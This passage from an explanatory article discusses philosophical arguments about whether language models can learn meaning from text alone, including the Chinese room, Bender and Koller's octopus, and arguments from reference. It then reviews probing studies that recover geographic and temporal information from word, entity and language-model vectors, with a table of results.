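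Khamassi and colleagues also adapt John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules. In their version, the person has only a dictionary of how likely each word is to follow another. The intuition that this person does not understand Chinese may not carry over to a language model, which uses the whole preceding text, not just the last word.

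### Can text alone provide meaning?

The best-known argument that a system cannot learn meaning from text alone is Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. A system trained only on text is given only the expressions, so they argue that it cannot learn the relation. In their thought experiment, a very intelligent octopus taps an undersea cable between two English speakers on separate islands and learns to predict their replies well enough to impersonate one of them. Then the other asks how to defend herself against a bear using some sticks, and the octopus, which has never encountered bears or sticks, cannot give useful advice.

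Applied to neighbour lists, the argument is that the contexts in which words appear do not establish what the words refer to. The vectors for "france" and "spain" are close, but that closeness does not connect either vector to a country. The argument concerns learning from text alone, so it does not directly cover models that also learn from images, or vision models like DINOv3.

In one reply, *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill dispute the importance of reference. They argue that much of a word's meaning lies in its conceptual role, which is its relations to other concepts. People use many words competently without being able to point to what they stand for. On this view, the right place to look for meaning is in the relations between a model's internal states. Neighbours are then relevant evidence, although they capture only one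 kind of relation, and a crude one.

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen instead argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024) that a model's words may refer. They draw on the philosophical view that a word's reference depends on its history in a community of speakers. Speakers can use a name to refer to a person they know almost nothing about, because they learned it from others who used it for that person. A model's words might similarly get their reference from the people who wrote its training text.

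A more empirical reply is that text contains much information about the world. Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes to recover the locations of places and the dates of historical figures from Llama 2's contextual vectors, and took the probes' success as evidence of grounded representations. Karkada and colleagues similarly describe a model's arrangement of colours in a wheel as a form of "perceptual grounding".

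Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested whether such results require more than word associations. He ran the same kind of probe on static vectors, including "entity vectors" that each represent one Wikipedia article instead of a word, so Paris in France and Paris in Texas have separate vectors. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation that a probe's predictions explain, for places and people not used in training.

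| Vectors | Latitude | Longitude | Year of death | Median error for places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 3,480 km |
| Entity vectors | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 758 km |

Static vectors therefore contain much of the information, though Llama's predictions for places are much more precise. Most of its advantage comes from putting places in the right country. Predicting the average position of each place's country would give an $R^2$ of about 0.96, and every set of vectors was poor at ordering places within a country. Barenholtz concludes that a probe's success alone cannot show whether the vectors contain a model of the world or a record of which words occur together. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about places in New York City,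 where the probe's $R^2$ for Llama-2-7B is only 0.22, which clues in the names could explain.

When Barenholtz left a continent out of training, every probe did worse on that continent than a guess of the average position would have. This doesn't rule out an internal map, because a linear probe may extrapolate badly even if a map is present. If the vectors for places lie on a curved surface, as Karkada and colleagues' theory suggests, a straight-line fit to some continents can fail on another. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) also finds signs that models represent longitude non-linearly. It calls the temporal and geographic structure it recovers "grounded information", but notes that grammatical variation might explain the temporal part.

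Bender and Koller could accept all of these results. The probe learns from latitudes that people supply, so the probe, not the model, connects the vectors to positions on the Earth. Mandelkern and Linzen would look for the connection in the history of the words. On their view, two models could have identical neighbour lists but differ in whether their words refer to anything, if one had learned from human writing and the other from random strings that happened to have the same statistics.
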